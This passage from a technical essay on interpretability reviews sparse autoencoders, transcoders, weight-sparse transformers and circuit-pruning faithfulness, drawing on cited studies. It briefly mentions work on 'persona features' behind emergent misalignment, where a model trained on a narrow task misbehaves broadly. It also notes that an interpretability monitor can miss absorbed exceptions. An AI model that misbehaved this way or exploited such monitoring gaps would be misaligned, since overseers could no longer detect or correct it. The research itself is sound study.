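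The toy network lends some support to the first objection. Because it is entirely linear, its three hidden values can be rotated without changing what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that some rotation gives the mixture exactly the role that h₃ had and produces a new pair of disconnected and dormant directions. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to call h₃ the real carrier and the mixture an illusion. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to combine the MLP's activity with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The numbers in the table are therefore good evidence against the MLP direction being where GPT-2 normally stores the order of the names, whether or not one calls it an illusion.

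### A small share of a large model's activity

A newer experiment shows that a behaviour of a large language model can depend on a small part of the variance in its activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make the model likely to say a particular word. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the residual stream would affect that token's logit at the same or later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gave one direction per token at each layer.

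They then took the model's activity for a concept, such as a sport, and subtracted its average activity for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result as a sum of 16 token directions with non-negative weights. This sum typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of the concept's activity.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, such as soccer for rugby, by changing only one part of the activity. They rescaled all changes to the same size and counted how often the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers.

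| Activity exchanged | New item among the top five |
|---|---|
| The two items' own token directions | 88% |
| The part built from 16 token directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Holding the relevant token directions at their original values throughout the run reduced the remainder's effect to zero. The small part therefore controls which item the model outputs, and the remainder affects the output only through the small part.

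Gurnee and colleagues chose the token directions for their effect on words and then tested which word the model output, so some advantage for these directions was likely. But their method did not guarantee that the useful part would be so small. The part built from token directions never exceeded 10% of the variance across whole activation vectors, so an explanation that kept 90% of the variance could in principle omit all of it.

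The activity outside the token directions is important for other behaviours. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that without the activity along the token directions, Claude could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. A researcher who kept only the activity along these directions would therefore miss most of what the model does with language.

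The token directions also don't lie in a low-dimensional subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so the directions may span all of it. The description is short because only about 25 directions are strongly active at a time. These change with the input, so no fixed projection onto 25 directions would give the same description.

### When a few directions are enough

The amount of discarded variance can still limit the error if one knows how sensitive the later layers are. Suppose that moving the activation vector by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most L. Then

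root-mean-square error ≤ L × √(discarded variance).

The percentage explained doesn't appear in this bound. In the plural-subject example, when the weight on the plural direction is 1, both L and the discarded variance are 1. The error can therefore be as large as 1, the output's own standard deviation, even though the projection explains 99% of the activity. In a deep network, a guaranteed value of L is often far too large to be useful, like the worst-case error estimates of Gross and colleagues.

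A low-dimensional account therefore needs direct tests. It is a safe summary of the network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs if the network gives nearly the same outputs, including its mistakes, when it receives only the projected activity. The test inputs should be different from those used to choose the directions. The four-dimensional version of the bracket model passes this test on familiar patterns, so the fourth premise causes little error there.

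Showing that the network uses those directions also requires causal tests. If patching a direction changes the output but patching the whole layer does not, the patch may be activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. To check for this in an MLP, researchers can remove the part of the direction that the down-projection discards and see whether the effect remains.

Checking whether a projection predicts a model's behaviour in new situations requires inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Friedman and colleagues could construct such inputs because they knew exactly which patterns and depths the bracket model was trained on. It is harder to tell which inputs are new for a language model trained on much of the internet. Even a projection that has passed every test may omit a direction that matters on an untested input.

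## Replacing neurons with a larger set of rarely active units

A fixed projection onto a few directions loses the information in the other directions. The first way around this limit is to describe each input with a few directions chosen for it from a much larger set. Sparse autoencoders learn such a set from a network's activity. Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying them to language models with billions of parameters.

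### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer that is much wider than the activation vectors it receives. Researchers record activation vectors x from the network they want to explain and train the autoencoder to reproduce them, leaving the original network unchanged. Many papers call the autoencoder's hidden units "features", but "unit" is safer because it is an open question whether a unit matches a feature that the original network uses.

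The first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each unit i:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The second half, the decoder, adds up one learned direction dᵢ per unit and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … .

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most units to zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty left out the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower it without changing the reconstruction, by making every activation smaller and every direction proportionally longer.

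*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest activations for each token. This sets the number of active units directly and avoids shrinking their activations, a side effect of the penalty.

For example, a two-dimensional layer might store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three units can use those directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all constants set to zero.

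| Active features | Activation vector | Units | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

All three features affect the layer's first coordinate, but each unit responds to only one feature. Although there are more units than dimensions, a reader usually needs to look at only one unit. When two features are active together, the reconstruction is half as long as it should be, so the method relies on features being rarely active, as the theory of reading features back from a layer suggests.

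### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reads and reproduces the same vector, so it describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. Transcoders, as Shi and colleagues describe them, extend the method to a layer's computation. A transcoder for an MLP block has the same encoder and decoder, but x is now the block's input and the target is the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + penalty.

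Each unit then acts as a small rule. Its encoder weights determine when it becomes active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream.

In the network that computes every AND of 1,000 inputs with 10,000 neurons, about 100 neurons are active when inputs A and B are on. A transcoder could instead have one unit for each pair of inputs. The unit for A and B would be ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1), and its decoder direction would reproduce the combined effect of those 100 neurons. The transcoder would need 499,500 units, about 50 times the number of neurons, but only one would be active.

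A transcoder fitted to inputs with two active features can be slightly wrong about inputs with three. When A, B and C are all on, for example, three units are active and their contributions to the reading for "A and B" add up to about 1.2, while the original network gives about 1.1. A transcoder can also reproduce a block's output without following the same steps, so its rules are hypotheses about the block until someone tests them by intervention.

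### Millions of units, a few hundred active

Two large studies from 2024 give an idea of the scale, though newer models have long since surpassed the ones studied. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

| Units | Inactive on all of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
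| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

In all three, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, which in the largest is fewer than one unit in 100,000. Each reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

This makes the layer easier to explain on a single input but harder to explain on all inputs, because there are far more units to read about. A list of 300 units is still about nine times Ramaswamy's limit of 32 concepts, and it covers one token at one point in the model. But a reader can look up those 300 labels, or just the most active ones, without knowing the other 33 million.

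The set also requires many weights. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 units, a typical size in research, has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights per unit when it is built for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B. That makes about 1.07 billion weights to describe one point in a model that has 8 billion in total.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on 40 billion tokens of activity from GPT-4, and kept permanently inactive units to 7% of the total. They tested it by replacing the model's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. A common score for this test applies the faithfulness formula to the model's loss, with zero ablation of that residual stream as the baseline. The autoencoder scored 98.2%. However, zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets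 a high score. If the original loss were 2 and the loss after zero ablation were 12, a score of 98.2% would still mean a loss of 2.18.

Gao and colleagues therefore compared the altered model with ordinary models trained on less compute. Its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This second measure is more informative because the abilities gained from the last 90% of the compute are probably among those people most want explained.

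### Error that more units do not remove

The reconstruction improves as the set of units grows, but apparently not without limit. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error with a formula that depends on the total number of units and the number active, and the fit was substantially better with a term that doesn't shrink as the total grows. For 128 active units on GPT-4's activity, their formula gives these values:

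| Units in total | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 34% |
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 23% |
| Unlimited | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation, so the exact figure means little. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activity may have no sparse structure and might even be noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error, e = x − x̂, of existing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder may lack a unit for a feature that a larger set of units could include. Its error then contains that feature's direction multiplied by the feature's value, and a linear function of x can estimate this contribution. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear map from x to e, which predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder.

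By contrast, the remainder, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the number of units grew, provided that the number of active units was fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat, though fewer autoencoders were available to check this. Searching for better activations with the same directions cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

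Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error to test whether the nonlinear part contained features that more units could capture. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its units were slightly harder to describe. That difference is small, so the experiment only suggests that more units won't capture the nonlinear error. The evidence that this error affects the model's performance is stronger, since each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

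This causes problems when tracing a circuit through such units. Errors build up when x̂ replaces x at every layer. If each of 32 replacements preserved 95% of a signal and the losses multiplied, only 19% would survive. Researchers can avoid this by adding e back at each layer, since x̂ + e equals x exactly. The model then behaves as before, but the circuit contains an error term at each layer that no label describes, and part of the behaviour may pass through it. Engels and colleagues say that circuit analysis relies on large error terms. They could predict at most about 10% of one layer's error from autoencoders on the components that feed into it.

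A faithfulness score for a circuit of such units therefore depends on whether the error terms are kept. Keeping them makes the circuit look more faithful than its labelled units are, while removing them lowers the circuit's score because of the autoencoder's errors.

### Splitting and absorption

The units also change with the size of the set. Templeton and colleagues found one unit for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two related units in the next, and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. They call this feature splitting. The larger sets also covered concepts missing from the smallest, such as earthquakes, which had a group of units.

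Because of splitting, there is no single correct number of units for a text about San Francisco. Splitting also makes sparsity a weak measure of simplicity by itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder with a unit for every possible direction could reconstruct any vector perfectly with one active unit. Its description of each input would be as short as possible but would reveal no structure. For the same reason, they consider it unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of autoencoders of different sizes.

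In absorption, a specific unit takes over part of a general unit's job. Suppose a layer represents "the word begins with S" along one direction and "the word is *short*" along a perpendicular one, each with length 1. The activation vector for "short" is the sum of the two. An autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

| Units active on "short" | Activations | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
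| "Begins with S" and "is *short*" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One unit along the sum of the two directions | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second way has the lower loss, so training can produce a "begins with S" unit that is active on every such word except "short". A label based on the texts that activate it most would be wrong about that exception. Limiting the number of active units directly has a similar effect, because the combined unit leaves room for another unit to be active. A monitor that used only the general unit would miss exceptions like "short", although the network still represents the property.

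Researchers cannot find a unit for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them, even in the largest set. Concepts that appear often in the training text were much more likely to have a unit. Rare behaviour is therefore the most likely to be missing from the set, and it often interests people who study a model's failures.

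### Dictionaries close to their random start

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether standard tests can distinguish good units from arbitrary ones. They first generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder on this activity, each with as many units as there were directions.

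When some features were much more common than others, the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all for common features. The fourth, which keeps the k largest activations for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of the directions, while one of the other types found only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

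Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because their artificial features were independent. But their test was harder than a real model in one respect, because its active features interfered with each other more. With random directions, the squared interference on one feature from 19 others in 100 dimensions averages 0.19, while 159 others in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would produce only 0.07. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma, so the artificial test shows that recovery can fail badly but not how often it does.

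Next they trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and restricted how much some of them could change during training. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In another, the decoder stayed fixed at its starting values, and in a third, the encoder's weights stayed fixed. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder with 160 active units. A single-unit probe predicts a concept from one well-chosen unit. Guessing scores 0.50.

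| Version | Variance explained | Single-unit probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps the values of selected units between inputs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

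Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 randomly chosen units and use each description to predict which texts would activate the unit. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% accurate for the version near its random start.

Several of these tests are easy to pass for reasons that have little to do with learned features. The probe picks the best of 73,728 units, and some will match a concept by chance. The editing test trains a mask to choose which units to swap, so it can find a useful combination of units that mean little individually. The description test uses random texts as negative examples, and these seldom contain the near misses that would show a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored well on an earlier test of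 this type.

A high score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that a set of units matches the network's own features. Identification, the third level on Shi and colleagues' scale, requires evidence that could not also be obtained from near-random directions.

### What the defence can claim

The near-random version learns more than its name suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 0.02 with any given feature, but turning it that far can raise the overlap to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an exact match is practically impossible under this constraint, but a unit with an overlap of 0.6 can still respond mainly to one feature.

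Its encoder was also trained, and the encoder determines when a unit is active, which the probe and the description test both measure. With the encoder's weights fixed instead, only about 30% of the units had descriptions that predicted more than 70% of cases correctly. The single-unit probe's advantage over the guessing level of 0.50 also shrank by more than a third.

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each of three measures. Trained autoencoders had a statistically significant lead in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for single-unit probes and 20 for causal editing. The researchers, who have also developed their own type of sparse autoencoder, present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

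A unit can be useful even if it isn't a basic part of the network, provided that someone tests the claim about what it does. Templeton and colleagues found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the adding. When they forced the unit to five times its usual maximum on a function that multiplied 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Another unit was active on coding errors in several programming languages, and raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code. These results support specific labels much better than a description score does, although activations several times the normal maximum may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

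Work from 2025 and 2026 gives the defence further examples. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which five of them co-wrote, that used sparse autoencoders to interpret features involved in a language model's reasoning. They also cite 2025 work on "persona features" that control emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow task misbehaves much more widely. In a 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that such features are useful in particular settings for detection and intervention, including monitoring a concept and steering or editing a model.

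Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in applications, however. Korznikov and colleagues list studies from 2025 in which simpler methods did better, including at steering. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks and gave this research a lower priority. People may not need a sparse autoencoder to monitor for a concept they can name in advance, because they can train a classifier on examples to detect it. The case for learned units is stronger in discovery, where nobody yet knows what to look for and a later experiment can check the findings.

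### A fair comparison with neurons

Neurons can also give small circuits, as the work on subject–verb agreement showed, so the larger set needs some other advantage over them. Gao and colleagues measured how many output tokens changed when they ablated one of these units in GPT-2 small. The effective share was 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for one coordinate of the residual stream. But those coordinates are a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show how MLP neurons would have done if measured before the down-projection.

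Templeton and colleagues compared their units with MLP neurons and found that a language model's descriptions were significantly more accurate for 100 random units than for 100 random neurons. For 82% of the units they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the unit. This rules out single neurons as substitutes for those units, but a small group of neurons might still work. A unit that added up twelve independent neurons with equal variance would have a correlation of only 0.29 with each, even though a list of those neurons would describe it completely.

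A fair test would use the same behaviour, inputs and ablation for both kinds of unit, and would report the result with and without the autoencoder's error terms. It would also account for the number of candidates, because a search over 131,072 learned units at one point in Llama 3 8B has about nine times as many chances of a lucky match as a search over the 14,336 neurons of one block. Both searches therefore need a comparison with random directions. The descriptions should be tested on near misses as well as random text, and on weak activations as well as strong ones.

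In a test closer to what a reader needs, Gao and colleagues wrote a simple explanation for each unit, using short patterns of tokens, and predicted the unit's activations from it. They then ran GPT-2 small on the activity reconstructed from those predictions, so that only the explained part of each unit could contribute. The model predicted text better than if they had explained only pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser autoencoders did better still. Running the same test on neurons, with explanations of the same total length, would directly measure whether neurons or autoencoder units allow the shorter faithful account.

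## Training networks whose behaviour fits in a few neurons

Sparse autoencoders miss part of the activity of the network they describe. The second way around the argument is to train a different network whose own neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can look at all of them.

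### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual-stream width of 2,048, and the team trained them on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if it keeps two entries in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if its next update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually lowers the number allowed to be nonzero, in most runs over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

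Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop responding. The models also have a dense table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. Activations are also mildly sparse, with a quarter of them nonzero at each point.

Because the limit applies to nonzero weights, a layer can become wider without using more of them. The table compares two square weight matrices.

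| | Width 1,024 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |
| Nonzero entries | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Nonzero entries per neuron | 8 | 4 |
| Bits needed to record which entries are nonzero | about 69,000 | about 86,000 |

The wider matrix can represent more functions with the same number of nonzero weights, because the position of each weight also carries information.

### Circuits for 20 coding tasks

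The OpenAI team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to choose between a single and a double quote to close a string. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

The circuits for these tasks consist of nodes and edges. A node is either a neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a residual-stream coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit with a single neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one coordinate therefore has three nodes and two edges.

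To find a small circuit, the team gave each node a number τ, kept the nodes with τ above zero and fixed the others at their average activation on general code. Gradient descent then adjusted the numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. The switch between keeping and removing a node is a step, which has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A node is in or out of the circuit at every token position, unlike in the circuits of Arora and colleagues.

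The team compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss, and ablating them severely damaged the model's performance.

The team's main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. Ten neurons that read from ten coordinates have 100 edges in a dense layer, but only about ten if one weight in ten is nonzero. Part of the difference in edge count could therefore appear even if both circuits had the same nodes. Having fewer edges does leave less to explain, but the result doesn't mean that the behaviour involves a sixteenth as many neurons.

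### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. The string begins with `("` or `('`, each a single token. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. A second neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign distinguishes double quotes from single quotes.

Both neurons write to the residual stream, and an attention head in a later layer reads the results. The detector supplies the head's key, which determines where the head attends. The type neuron supplies the value, which is what the head copies. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends most strongly to the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote. If the quote's attention score were 6 and the other 19 tokens scored 0, the quote would receive

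e⁶/(e⁶ + 19),

or more than 95% of the attention. The head then copies the type to the last token, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

| Quantity | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|
| Detector neuron | Positive | Positive |
| Type neuron | Positive | Negative |
| Head's output at the last token | Positive | Negative |
| Predicted token | `")` | `')` |

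The two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other code, so the circuit doesn't fully explain even these few components. Outside the task, one of the head's output nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but other nodes have less consistent meanings.

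### Counting brackets and predicting a mistake

Another task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. In the circuit for this task, one value coordinate of an attention head detects opening brackets. The head attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is an average:

signal = (opening brackets so far)/(tokens so far).

A later attention head promotes `]]` if this signal is above a threshold. The invented numbers below show when this method fails.

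| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Prediction with a threshold of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |

The OpenAI team predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then triggered them. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and sufficiently long nested lists made the unpruned model predict `]`. These correct predictions are better evidence for the explanation than its small size, because they were about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

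Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may count brackets by averaging too, or long lists may be difficult for some other reason.

To get a short description of this circuit, the team removed a step in which attention in the next layer repeats and amplifies the depth signal, and scaled up the original signal to compensate. The six coordinates in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description leaves out another 11 attention coordinates and 48 neurons, which have a further 1,217 edges. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

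### Why a wider network can be easier to read

Making the weights sparser in a network of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. The OpenAI team improved this trade-off by widening the network without adding layers. When they also held the number of nonzero weights fixed, the wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

This counts against the argument that wide networks can't have short explanations. The wider models have more neurons to search through, yet each task needs fewer edges. A possible reason is that many connections per neuron make a network harder to read than many neurons do. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons in a dense layer quadruples the number of connections, but only doubles it if each neuron has four connections. But the experiment changed the number of neurons and the connections per neuron together, so it can't separate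 their effects.

A second measure of simplicity gives partial support. The team replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch and checked whether the circuit still worked. If it does, an explanation only has to specify when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but wider models with the same number of nonzero weights also tended to do better on this test, while models with sparser weights generally did worse, even though their circuits had fewer edges.

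Longer training also had a cost. It improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### When pruning builds its own circuit

These comparisons depend on searching for a few nodes that solve a task, without checking that they solve it the same way the whole model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three new tasks with models trained on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense model on two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models needed fewer, and the difference was smaller.

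Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task: after a phrase such as "when Leo ran," predict "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. The resulting circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30, so a search can find nodes that together give a desired answer even if the model never uses them that way.

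Circuits for a sensible task could also follow the wrong rule. The model had to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the person named first, here "her". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the resulting circuits gave it a probability near zero.

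Normalisation before the output makes the search easier. Removing most nodes shrinks the vector, and normalisation then scales up the contributions of those that remain. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Generalisation to the new sentences improved in a larger model but got worse in a smaller one.

Drori presents these results as a flaw in the pruning method, not as evidence against sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori suggests in hindsight that mean ablation might be more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit has independent support because it predicted a new mistake by the full model, which would be unlikely if the search had merely assembled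 the circuit. Most of the 20 tasks have no such check, so the 16-fold figure is stronger evidence of how small a working circuit can be than of what the models really do.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Widening a trained network and measuring its accuracy tests the idea about connections without searching for circuits. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did this with small networks that evaluate formulas such as "x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all on, or x₅, x₆, x₇ and x₈ are all on". Each group of four inputs is a clause.

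Suppose a neuron receives all eight inputs with a weight of 1 and computes

ReLU(x₁ + … + x₈ − 3).

It has an activation of 1 whenever exactly four inputs are on. There are 70 such patterns, but only two of them complete a clause, so the neuron gives 68 false alarms. Now split it into two neurons:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) and ReLU(x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈ − 3).

Each is active only when its own clause is complete. The number of neurons has doubled, but there are still eight input weights. The extra neuron adds an output weight, so Kong and colleagues remove the smallest weights elsewhere to keep the total fixed.

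They trained a network with eight neurons on a formula with eight clauses, then split each neuron in two and continued training. All three networks in the table had the same number of nonzero weights.

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% |
| Inputs divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Inputs divided by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

Dividing the inputs at random helps because it rarely leaves two clauses together in one neuron. With four inputs per clause, splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of clause pairs that share a neuron by a factor of about 128. But a random split can separate the inputs of a single clause. If each of eight neurons divides its 32 inputs into random halves, there is about a 43% chance that none of them keeps all four inputs of a given clause together. This may be why dividing by clause worked so much better.

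Kong and colleagues also calculated how much of a dimension each clause has to itself. For clause i with weight vector Wᵢ, this capacity is

(Wᵢ·Wᵢ)²/[(Wᵢ·W₁)² + (Wᵢ·W₂)² + …],

which is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to all the others and ½ if it exactly matches one other. Splitting raised the total capacity, and the increase closely tracked the gain in accuracy when the researchers varied the number of neurons.

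Splitting also improved image classifiers, especially those with few neurons. On one dataset of 100 classes, a dense layer of 32 neurons split four ways matched an ordinary layer with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. As a control, Kong and colleagues used the same numbers of neurons and weights but let the new neurons share inputs. These networks generally did worse than the ones with separate inputs, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the benefit.

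This supports the view that sharing connections causes much of the interference between features. The experiments measured accuracy and overlap, but not whether people could understand the neurons, and they did not include transformers. On real images, grouping the inputs by their estimated features worked no better than grouping them at random, so a split neuron doesn't necessarily represent a recognisable feature.

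### Explaining one weight at a time

Another possible advantage of a neuron with few connections is that each of its weights can be explained separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on general text, without choosing a task first, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions that tried to describe them, such as "the current token is a digit". To score a function f, the researchers compared four losses: L₀ for the original model, L for the model without the weight, L_f with the weight restored only where f is true, and L_n with it restored only where f is false. They defined

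recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_n − L₀)/(L − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only on tokens where f is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, and restoring it only on the other tokens leaves 0.0009. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for at most half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a function that is always true would get a perfect score.

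Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained by Drori, and Pythia with 70 million parameters. The last column of the table counts a weight only if its explanation held up reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
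|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison. The dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so at these rates it has more explained weights in total, but also far more unexplained ones. Of every 10,000 nonzero weights in the dense model, about 150 have a reliable explanation and about 9,850 do not. The sparse model has only about 200 nonzero weights for every 10,000 in the dense one, and about 19 of those have a reliable explanation, which leaves about 181 unexplained.

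One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for numbers with two or three digits. A label such as "detects numbers" omits this difference, which a reader can see by checking the nine weights.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. This may be partly because the Python functions could only test nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that their explanations describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, so knowing that a weight matters for two-digit numbers only partly explains the neuron.

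### The cost of sparse training

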